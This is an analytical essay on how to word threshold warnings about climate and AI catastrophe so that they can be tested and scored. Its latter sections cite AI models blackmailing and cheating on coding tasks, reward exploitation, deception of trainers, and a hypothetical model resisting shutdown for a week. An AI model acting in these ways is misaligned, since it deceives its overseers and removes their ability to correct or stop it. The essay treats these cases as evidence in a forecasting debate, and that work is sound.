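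Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that in the favourable case with a known threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement". According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about the climate threshold can never fall close enough to zero for that. Countries then have to enforce the agreement themselves, but they can use a limit they have set and know exactly. In the game, a €6 fine for buying fewer than 15 chips would be enough to deter students, because a student who buys none saves only €5.25. The fine would work however uncertain the natural threshold was. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does something similar by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty.

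The fine makes people keep to the limit, but the limit may still be unsafe, so somebody has to decide how cautiously to set it. The approach still suits AI red lines, because governments can agree on a rule and a penalty without first agreeing on where the danger begins.

### The case against "tipping points"

If countries can enforce a threshold they admit to having chosen, they don't need to present it as a fact of nature. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that presenting a chosen threshold as a natural one also does harm.

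Kopp and colleagues first question the definition of "tipping point". The term now covers the Atlantic circulation, social cohesion, clean-energy prices and food waste, and they doubt that anyone can learn much from such a broad concept. The word "point" also suggests a precision that the evidence rarely supports.

Critics of the term "tipping point" accept that it attracts attention but doubt that it leads to action. People are more likely to act early on threats that seem certain and close, and governments often change policy after a visible disaster. New York, for example, spent heavily on climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Crossing a tipping point seldom causes such a visible event. Robert Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that "today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing".

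Their other two objections concern targets. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that climate negotiators commonly confused tipping points with the temperature limits they had agreed on, and both journalists and scientists have written of "the 1.5 °C tipping point". People who believe in such a point may give up once the world passes it, or they may see nothing happen and stop trusting scientists. Kopp and colleagues still value precise targets as milestones, as long as everyone calls them policy benchmarks. They suggest calling the physical dangers "potential surprises".

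Tim Lenton, who did much to establish the term "tipping point" in climate science, told Grist by email that the paper misrepresented efforts to clarify it. He said tipping points "are real and are well established" and that readers might wrongly conclude they don't exist. He also said that, in his experience, the term helps people understand the risks. He and three co-authors wrote about the future of tipping-point research in the same journal later in 2025.

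Lenton's point about reality doesn't answer the main criticism. Kopp and colleagues agree that ice sheets and ocean currents could change drastically, and object mostly to putting everything under one label. Lenton's experience with audiences is relevant, but it is one person's impression. The critics admit that they also have little evidence about audiences, and they present their claims about despair and lost credibility as hypotheses for others to test.

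### How audiences react

The most direct test is a 2022 experiment that Kopp and colleagues cite. Formanski and colleagues randomly assigned 381 people in Germany to one of four groups. One group read that warming would bring continuous change and saw a graph with a rising straight line. Another read about thresholds and tipping points and saw a graph with a curve that turned sharply upwards. The third read only general facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

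Readers of the message about thresholds rated abrupt change as more likely than readers of the gradual version did (5.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale, about half a standard deviation). But they didn't consider climate change riskier, more catastrophic or harder to control, and they felt just as able to do something about it. The researchers calculated that the answers about risk were about 80 times as probable if the messages made no difference as if they made one. Compared with no message, the two messages were equally effective at increasing donations to environmental groups, by about €7 out of a possible €50.

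These participants were mostly educated women who were already worried, so their concern had little room to grow. The texts were also short and abstract, and didn't say when a threshold might come.

*Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) tested longer texts on 851 adults in Norway. Average concern rose by 0.09 points on a five-point scale among people who read about tipping points and did not change among those who read about climate change in general. After reading, the groups differed by 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.27. With a difference of that size, a random reader of the tipping-point text would be more concerned than a random reader of the other text about 54% of the time. Part of the gap existed before the participants read the texts, and adjusting for that reduces it to 0.08. Only 13% of participants could give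 a correct example or feature of a tipping point, so many of them had only two or three minutes with an unfamiliar idea.

Other studies partly support both sides. Bellamy (2023) describes one in which 404 people watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down. Afterwards they were more concerned about climate change but thought abrupt change was less likely and further away. In another, with 287 respondents at the University of East Anglia, tipping points evoked a strong sense of helplessness. Formanski and colleagues found no sign that the wording itself causes helplessness, and their study is a better test of this because they assigned messages at random.

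Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, write that there is "no evidence" that talk of tipping points increases perceived risk, but the Norwegian study they cite did find a tiny increase. In their own focus groups with 29 employees of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, people's emotional reactions depended less on the terms than on what they assumed about timescale, likelihood and certainty, which speakers often left out. This may help explain why the label seems to matter so little.

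Threshold wording by itself therefore seems to do much less good than its early supporters hoped, and less harm than its critics fear. However, these experiments measured reactions within minutes, and the worry about credibility is about what people think years later, after a threshold or deadline has passed.

### Twelve years and 1.5 °C

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. They then asked the IPCC what the lower limit would require. Its report, published in October 2018, projected that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. In scenarios that kept warming at or close to 1.5 °C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The projected harm increased gradually with warming. For example, coral reefs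 would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C.

The year 2030 was thus a milestone on a route to a target, not the last chance to begin or the date of a disaster. But 2030 was 12 years away, and the *Guardian*'s headline began "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described a generation that believed the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally. That April, Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He wrote that harm was already occurring and that every half a degree mattered.

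The slogan also obscured how much harder the task gets with delay. Suppose emissions are 10% above their 2010 level when the cuts begin, so that they have to halve to reach the milestone. Halving them over 12 years takes cuts of 5.6% a year, but halving them over the four years from the end of 2026 takes cuts of 16% a year. Someone who thinks "12 years" means the time left before starting will begin when the milestone is impossible to reach.

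Countdowns can distort planning too. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) points out that a later slogan, "only seven years", makes anything slower look pointless, including new nuclear plants and research on cleaner aircraft. Yet a measure that removes some of the last emissions in 2050 is as valuable as one that removes the same amount today. The essay also blames such language for defeatism, quoting the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who in 2019 called the point of no return "in sight and hurtling toward us". It doesn't measure that effect, and the experiment by Formanski and colleagues is some evidence against the claim.

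The target did have some of the benefits expected under the coordination argument. In 2019 Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal duty, on advice that drew on the IPCC report, and many other countries adopted similar dates. Global emissions still rose. As in the game, countries pledged less than the shared goal required and cut less than they had pledged.

In 2024 the global temperature was about 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization, making it the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. The Paris target refers to a long-term average, usually over 20 years, so one year above 1.5 °C didn't mean that the world had missed it. In 2025 Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues calculated that the first such year most probably falls within the 20-year period that reaches the limit. But with a 20-year average, nobody can confirm the crossing until about a decade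 after it happens, which makes the target a poor trigger for action.

No sudden global change happened that year, and the IPCC had not predicted one. This is also weak evidence about the physical thresholds, because there is a lag between crossing a threshold and tipping. In October 2025 Guterres said that overshooting 1.5 °C had become inevitable, and the aim shifted to keeping the overshoot small and short. That aim is sensible if 1.5 °C is a safety limit, but it must have puzzled anyone who thought disaster would begin suddenly at that temperature.

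### False alarms

Whether such people now trust scientists less is unknown. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after the crossing. The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States and found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. But in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported that, in surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, a county's actual false-alarm record did not predict whether residents took protective action. Casualties are a more objective measure than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

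Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory in 2015. Their participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes warned of frost when none came. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both the decisions and the participants' willingness to follow the advice. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost can keep people's trust after a mild night, because they knew a mild night was more likely.

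Tornado warnings come often enough for people to learn how reliable they are. Warnings of global catastrophe cover long periods and rarely have clear outcomes, so a single failure may have more influence on whether people trust later warnings, or people may forget it.

### Warnings about AI

Researchers have run few experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI. In the largest, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems.

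The experiment did not compare a threshold with a gradual rise in danger, or follow readers past a date described as the last chance. Someone deciding whether to say "after this point it will be too late" or "control gets harder every year" therefore has to rely mostly on the climate studies, in which the choice made little difference to how worried people were. Those studies may be a poor guide, because most people have heard about climate change for decades and have had much less time to form an opinion on losing control of AI.

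## Writing a claim that can turn out false

Threshold wording seems to affect readers so little that rewording a warning to make it testable probably won't make it much less persuasive, and it lets other people find out whether the warning was right. Adding a date is not enough to make a claim testable, because its assumptions, its probabilities or an unstated lag can still protect it from refutation.

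### Claims that no observation can refute

"There is a level of AI ability beyond which people lose control" is an existence claim without bounds. Popper explained why no finite set of observations can refute such a claim. One white raven would refute "all ravens are black" and prove "there are white ravens." No number of black ravens can prove the first claim or refute the second, because nobody can search everywhere and for all time. If models reach some level of ability and people keep control, the threshold may still lie at a higher level. People could confirm the AI claim only by crossing the threshold.

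Popper did not consider such claims false or useless. For years chemists searched for element 72 without success. Then Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory of the atom, and chemists found the element, which they named hafnium. The claim that it existed became testable once chemists knew from a theory what to look for.

A threshold claim becomes testable if its author says that the threshold lies below some value x and that its effects will show within t years of reaching x. Suppose someone claims that the threshold for losing control of AI lies below a time horizon of one month, and that within two years of a model reaching that horizon, a developer will try to shut down a model and fail. If a model reaches it in 2027 and every attempted shutdown through the end of 2029 succeeds, the claim is false. Its author can propose a higher threshold, but that is a new claim.

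### Assumptions that absorb a failure

The prediction about shutdowns depends on the threshold and on the assumptions that the evaluators measured the time horizon correctly, that developers did not greatly improve their safeguards in the meantime, and that someone would report a failed shutdown. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone does not show which.

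Popper listed four ways to save a theory from a failed prediction. Its defenders can add a new assumption, change a definition, question the observer's reliability, or question the reasoning that led to the prediction. A defender of an AI warning could say that the lag is longer than expected, that this was not real automation, that the tests missed the danger, or that the theory never implied the prediction. Any of these may be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that an observation can be mistaken and that scientists often keep a theory despite conflicting evidence. But he thought Marxists had gone much further, adding assumptions after their predictions failed until nothing could count against their theory. He admired Einstein for predicting that light bends towards massive bodies. Physicists at the time had little reason to expect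 this, and a failed prediction could have refuted Einstein's theory.

Popper's main remedy was a rule that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He also wanted scientists to accept a new assumption only if it made the theory more testable. "The lag must be longer" fails this second rule unless the author states the new lag. "Better safeguards prevented it" can pass, because it implies that companies with weaker safeguards should have had failed shutdowns.

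### Scoring a probability

Popper had trouble fitting probabilities into his account of falsifiability. Even 20 heads in a row do not contradict the claim that a coin is fair, since a fair coin produces such a run about once in a million tries. He concluded that scientists have to decide to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. That works for a long series of coin tosses, but not for a single event that someone gives a 60% chance.

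A scoring rule measures how far off a probability was instead of declaring it true or false. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q, the score they should expect is

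(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 30% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 10% to sound reassuring raises that to 0.25, and saying 0% raises it to 0.30. The rule therefore rewards people for stating what they believe.

Forecasters can score well without predicting anything interesting. Someone who gives a 99% chance that AI models will improve next year will almost certainly get an excellent score, but nobody will learn anything about a threshold from that forecast.

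### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) holds that data support a claim only if they fit it and the claim probably would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Suppose the claim is that AI research has begun to speed itself up. Growing time horizons fit this claim, but they would also grow if their doubling time stayed constant, so their growth is not a severe test. A prediction that the doubling time will halve is a more severe test, because it is much more likely to fail if the claim is false.

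Choosing the measure after seeing the results also makes a test less severe. Suppose an author looks at ten measures of AI progress, each with a 5% chance of showing an acceleration by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does is 40%. An author who reports only that one will seem to have run a test with a 5% risk of a false positive.

Mayo argues against statisticians and philosophers who would replace ordinary significance tests with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Its defenders accept that the ratio doesn't depend on how severe the test was, and many think it shouldn't, because all the evidence is in the data. Mayo objects that the ratio is therefore unaffected by how many hypotheses someone tried before reporting one. It also compares only the two hypotheses named. For example,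 one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" over it infinitely strongly, but it does almost nothing to rule out 30%. Similarly, a steady doubling time is strong evidence against "AI progress has stalled" but isn't evidence that progress is running away.

A Bayesian can reply that anyone who knew about all ten measures would use all ten results, but readers can do that only if the author discloses all ten. On either view, authors should name in advance the measure and every serious alternative to their claim.

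### What a safe crossing shows

AI systems have already passed some levels of ability that people once feared, and nothing terrible has followed. How reassuring that is depends on how long the harm would take to appear after a threshold is passed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) compares this delay to the time between ice cracking under a skater and breaking. The skater can still turn back during that time, but in the paper's model nobody notices the crack, so people learn that they went too far only when the ice breaks.

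Let F be the probability, before looking for harm, that the process has already crossed the line. Let d be the chance that harm would be visible by now if it has. If harm of this kind occurs only beyond the line, then the probability of having crossed it, after seeing no harm, is

F(1 − d) / (1 − Fd)

Take F = 0.4 and d = 0.25, and imagine 1,000 such cases. The process has crossed the line in 400 of them, and harm is visible in 100 of those. That leaves 900 cases without visible harm, of which 300 have crossed, so the probability is one third. With d = 1, every crossing would have shown itself and the probability is zero. (The calculation for Kokotajlo's forecast used the same formula with F = 0.2.)

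A long lag can keep the probability close to 40%, but cannot raise it above that. It is therefore a mistake to grow more certain of a hidden disaster simply because nothing has happened.

The value of d depends on when the crossing would have happened. Suppose the lag averages ten years and harm is equally likely to appear in any year after the crossing, if it has not already appeared. If the possible crossing was 20 years ago, d is about 86% and the probability falls from 40% to 8%. If it was last year, d is about 10% and the probability only falls to 38%. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, make the same point about two histories that end at the same level. Survival is reassuring if the level rose early and then stayed put, but it conveys "almost no information" if the level rose sharply just now.

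AI seems to have advanced sharply and only recently, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the newest models are safe, unless the harm would appear within weeks.

How to respond when we may have crossed a threshold depends both on how probable that is and on how much stepping back would still help. In Liski and Salanié's model, a higher probability calls for more caution if stepping back can still limit the damage. If stepping back achieves little, a higher probability can call for less caution, because people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. An author who warns that we may already have crossed a threshold should therefore state what action could still achieve.

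### The parts of a testable claim

A threshold claim that other people can check has nine parts.

- The variable: what someone will measure, and how.
- The value at which the threshold lies.
- The condition under which the prediction applies, such as "if no international halt is in force".
- The outcome that will follow.
- The date by which the process will reach the threshold.
- The lag: how long after that the outcome may take to appear.
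- The probability.
- The resolution criteria: who decides, from which published source, and what happens if that source disappears.
- The concession: what the author will give up if the prediction fails.

Authors tend to leave out the concession, although it connects the prediction to the warning. Without it, an author whose prediction fails can repeat the warning unchanged.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He named no quantity that had passed a particular value and no consequence to expect by a particular date. Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point "at which AI begins to improve itself" and suggested that new research might support him. But nothing can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor also suggests that humanity can no longer turn back,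 and research on self-improving AI could not confirm that.

Further on, Altman wrote that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". This is consistent with the opening, because a point of no return can lie on a smooth curve, but it makes an observation that would prove him wrong even harder to think of. Some of his other claims are more testable because they give a date and an outcome. He expected 2026 to "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and thought that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. A probability and a definition of "novel insights" would have made the 2026 claim easy to score.

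### Rewriting "it will be too late"

"Once AI automates AI research, it will be too late" combines three claims: AI will automate the research, progress will then accelerate, and people will then be unable to correct what they have built. In December 2026, an author who believes all three could write:

1. Automation: by 31 March 2028, OpenAI will report that its agents completed, without human help, at least 90% of the research tasks they received that would take a person four to eight hours. Probability 70%.
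2. Acceleration: if so, the longest 50% time horizon that METR reports for a public model will grow at least thirtyfold in the 12 months after OpenAI's report. Probability 80%.
3. Control: if both happen, then within another 12 months a developer or a government evaluator will report that a model kept running for more than seven days after its developer tried to shut it down. Probability 40%.

The date in the automation prediction is OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher, but the company's announcement that it had met the target would be a poor criterion. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were still completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. Both statements can be true because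 the definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate.

The claim includes "without human help" because Fortune (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. But OpenAI grades itself and the mix of tasks can change, so the claim should specify the same mix as in October 2026, when the share was 35%.

The acceleration prediction needs a number that separates a real change from a continuing trend. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automation could compress "many years of progress" into months, but nobody can check that without figures for "many years" and "months". On the present trend, horizons grow tenfold in a year. To meet a threshold of thirtyfold, they would have to double about every 2.4 months. This is a fairly severe test, because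 an error that doubled the measured growth would raise the present trend only to twentyfold.

The criteria also have to specify how METR scores the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Kinniment and colleagues point out that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. METR might run out of difficult tasks because progress had accelerated. Cancelling the prediction would then be unfair to its author, but counting it as correct would give the author credit because measurement had failed.

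One fallback is METR's estimate of the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The author could require the whole interval of a new estimate to lie above 3. The criterion should refer to METR's published conclusion, since Anthropic may again redact the evidence behind it. The prediction is void if no new estimate appears.

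The control prediction specifies which action will no longer work, as a claim about a point of no return should. It also predicts something that people would survive to score, unlike a forecast of extinction. The author might reach the 40% by judging that, if research accelerates this much, there is a 60% chance that some developer will lose the ability to shut down a model, and a two-thirds chance that someone would notice and report the loss. The chance of a report is then 0.6 × 2/3 = 40%. If no report comes, the formula for a safe crossing gives 0.6 × (1/3) / (1 − 0.4), or one third. The author can therefore concede in advance that, without a report by the deadline, the probability that it is already too late falls from 60% to 33%.

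Suppose a sceptic gives the three predictions probabilities of 30%, 20% and 5%. The table lists their Brier scores in the order automation, acceleration, control.

| What happens | Author | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, acceleration and a failed shutdown | 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.49 | 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.90 = 2.03 |
| Automation and acceleration, no failed shutdown | 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.29 | 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.00 = 1.13 |
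| Automation, no acceleration | 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73 | 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53 |
| No automation by the date | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A conditional prediction is void if its condition fails, so the lower rows have fewer scores. The automation prediction has no condition because an author who publishes only conditional predictions may never receive a score. The table adds the scores because averaging them would give the automation prediction more weight when it fails than when it succeeds, and the author could then expect a better result by stating less than 70%.

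The author's best total is in the second row, where nobody reports a failed shutdown. Two correct predictions about the pace of research outweigh the one about control, on which the sceptic did better. But "too late" was a claim about control, so the author should publish the three scores separately and still make the concession.

Three predictions are also too few to settle reliably who is right. If the author's probabilities are exactly right, the sceptic still gets the better total 44% of the time, mostly because automation may not arrive by the date. If the sceptic's are exactly right, the author wins only 6% of the time. A win for the author is therefore about nine times as likely if the author is right than if the sceptic is, but a win for the sceptic is only about twice as likely if the sceptic is right. Both could learn more, and sooner, by adding predictions for 2027 on which they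 disagree just as sharply.

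## Testing a theory of AI catastrophe before any catastrophe

Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction after the event, so testing the theory behind it requires working out what the theory implies about the weaker AI systems that already exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument that advanced AI would cause human extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their critics complain that the argument implies almost nothing about present systems.

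### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is for AI to do all kinds of work, so they have a stake in the answer, but readers can check each step of their argument.

1. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about present training methods. AIs trained this way will have preferences alien to ours and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.
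2. A claim about present methods should have consequences for the AIs that those methods have already produced.
3. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".
4. The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer from present AIs fits a rival theory better.
5. They dismiss the evidence against them, which is that most AIs behave well most of the time.
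6. When something surprising happens, they explain afterwards that their theory allowed for it.

The fourth step concerns a list of six kinds of misbehaviour in the book's online appendix. They include a Claude model resorting to blackmail, another regularly cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour, unlike the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, so "human drives" explain this behaviour better.

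Both sides are partly right, because they compare the theory with different rivals. Suppose researchers had a 60% chance of catching a model blackmailing someone if AIs have alien drives, the same chance if they have human ones, and a 10% chance if they are easy to make nice. Catching one would then be six times as probable if AIs have alien drives as if they are easy to make nice, but it wouldn't help distinguish alien drives from human ones.

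Humanlike drives in an AI would not be much comfort, though. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Barnett and colleagues pointed out that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a different argument, which depends on AIs having alien preferences. That reply is a fair defense of the book's critics, but someone deciding whether to worry needs to consider both arguments.

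On the fifth step, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is a bit unfair, since people know from long experience how rarely coworkers do that. But if misbehaviour would support a theory, its absence must count against it. With the numbers above, researchers who looked for blackmail would have had a 40% chance of finding none under alien drives and a 90% chance under niceness.

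The sixth step is about track records. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make models with today's abilities friendly. Some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AIs would exploit flaws in the rewards they receive. A commenter on the forum objected that researchers had seen this long before. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away from it, so it rode in circles. In 2004 a Lego robot, rewarded for staying on a track, went back and forth along one straight section. If everyone in a field expects a result, that result doesn't support one theory over another.

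In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticise the probability estimates rather than the theory behind them. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has such a model for AI. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

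A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their estimates of catastrophic risk are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which of them is more accurate under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone could therefore overestimate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

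In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) go further. They write that such futures "can neither be proven or disproven" and that people can only judge how plausible they are. This is too pessimistic, because a scenario usually depends on several assumptions, and researchers can test some of them separately.

### Hard to test is not false

If nobody can check in advance whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, the claims that it will and that it won't are equally untestable, so untestability is no reason to prefer either. It is a reason to avoid certainty about both, and a forecaster who is 95% sure of either needs to explain why.

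A commenter who disagreed with Barnett and colleagues argued that logic is evidence too. The commenter reasoned that if a person can describe how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about stronger AIs, even if no current model could do it. This is a good argument that deception is possible, but it doesn't show how probable deception is. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a model, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Critics could avoid that complaint by describing in advance an experiment they would accept.

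Yudkowsky has answered the charge of unfalsifiability by saying that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. That is sometimes true. Nobody can predict the minute in which a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. A beginner playing against a strong chess program can predict who will win without being able to predict the program's moves.

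In both examples, however, we are confident because we have watched many earlier atoms and games. These theories also predict much of what happens before the final outcome, for instance that half of a large sample of atoms will decay in the first minute. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to predict the year of the disaster or the design of the AI. But if training reliably produces alien preferences, they should be able to predict how often models in unfamiliar situations will pursue goals that nobody trained them to have, and whether this becomes more common as models improve.

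Their critics, Barnett and colleagues, also have a theory to test, that "you do get what you train for". They argue that evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, while developers adjust every parameter of a model directly. A commenter replied that developers make these adjustments using a simple scoring rule and a simple updating rule, which would easily fit into a genome. Access to every parameter may therefore give developers much less control over a model's motives than Barnett and colleagues suggest. An experiment would be more convincing than either analogy. Researchers could train a model towards a stated value and measure how closely it keeps to that value in situations unlike its training.

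Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader raised a similar question, asking how they could know that if estimates of the risk are so unreliable. They argue in a footnote that the burden of evidence is asymmetric, because people who want governments to restrict freedom have to justify it. That is a reasonable rule for politics, but it doesn't show whether their claim about restrictions is true. People who never agreed to run a risk could similarly demand that the company creating it justify doing so.

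### Whether science can study extinction risk

In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), the AI researchers Kovarik and van Merwijk and the philosopher Ida Mattsson ask whether any scientific method could settle whether the danger is real, without taking a side themselves. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme, and ask what a formal model would need in order to test the usual argument for it. By analogy, a model in which the Moon stands still can't test the argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves.

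| Step in the argument | What a useful model needs | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | "Human" and "harm" are not ready-made parts of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal gains by using its surroundings as resources | Almost anything can be changed or dismantled | An online meeting space full of inert objects |
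| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which only the boat can crash |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | A world complex enough for restrictions to fail | A model of the Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

The designer must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. To prove anything with the model, experts must be able to find the best strategy for each goal, as they can for some simple forms of poker. But each condition in the table makes the model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be far too complicated to solve. Researchers could run experiments instead, but a direct experiment would require building the kind of powerful AI that might be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, could be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

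They have not proved this, and someone may still find a simpler model that meets the conditions. They also suggest dividing the problem into smaller questions and studying each with a manageable model. Even a proof of their hypothesis would not show that extinction is likely, because the hypothesis applies only to AIs that pursue a goal to an extreme that real AIs may never reach.

### What a gold medal was worth

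Evidence from smaller questions adds up slowly, as one of the few recorded bets between opposing sides shows. The rule for combining evidence is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve more gradually, discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. The following February, Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether, in any year up to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could earn gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

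The wording left a gap, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and a model trained after the contest could have seen the published solutions. Christiano later wrote on the prediction market Manifold, on a page for the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he preferred the stricter wording because it avoided judgement calls about whether a model had seen them.

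In July 2025 the gap turned out not to matter. Models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, according to a company researcher whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved to "yes" that December, with Christiano's agreement.

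The likelihood ratio is 16 / 8 = 2, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 / 84, or about 1.1, in favour of Christiano. Christiano had announced both figures in advance, as one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold or an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

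Even a two-to-one update is probably too large. A commenter called it "far too strong", since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a ratio of about 1.05. Christiano basically agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell others to update by two to one. The result also depended partly on luck, since a slightly different set of problems could have reversed it without any change in the models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

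The bet was also only distantly related to the main dispute, since the result of a mathematics contest is almost no evidence about whether an AI would turn against people. The two men had looked for a more relevant subject. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

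### Questions that would change minds

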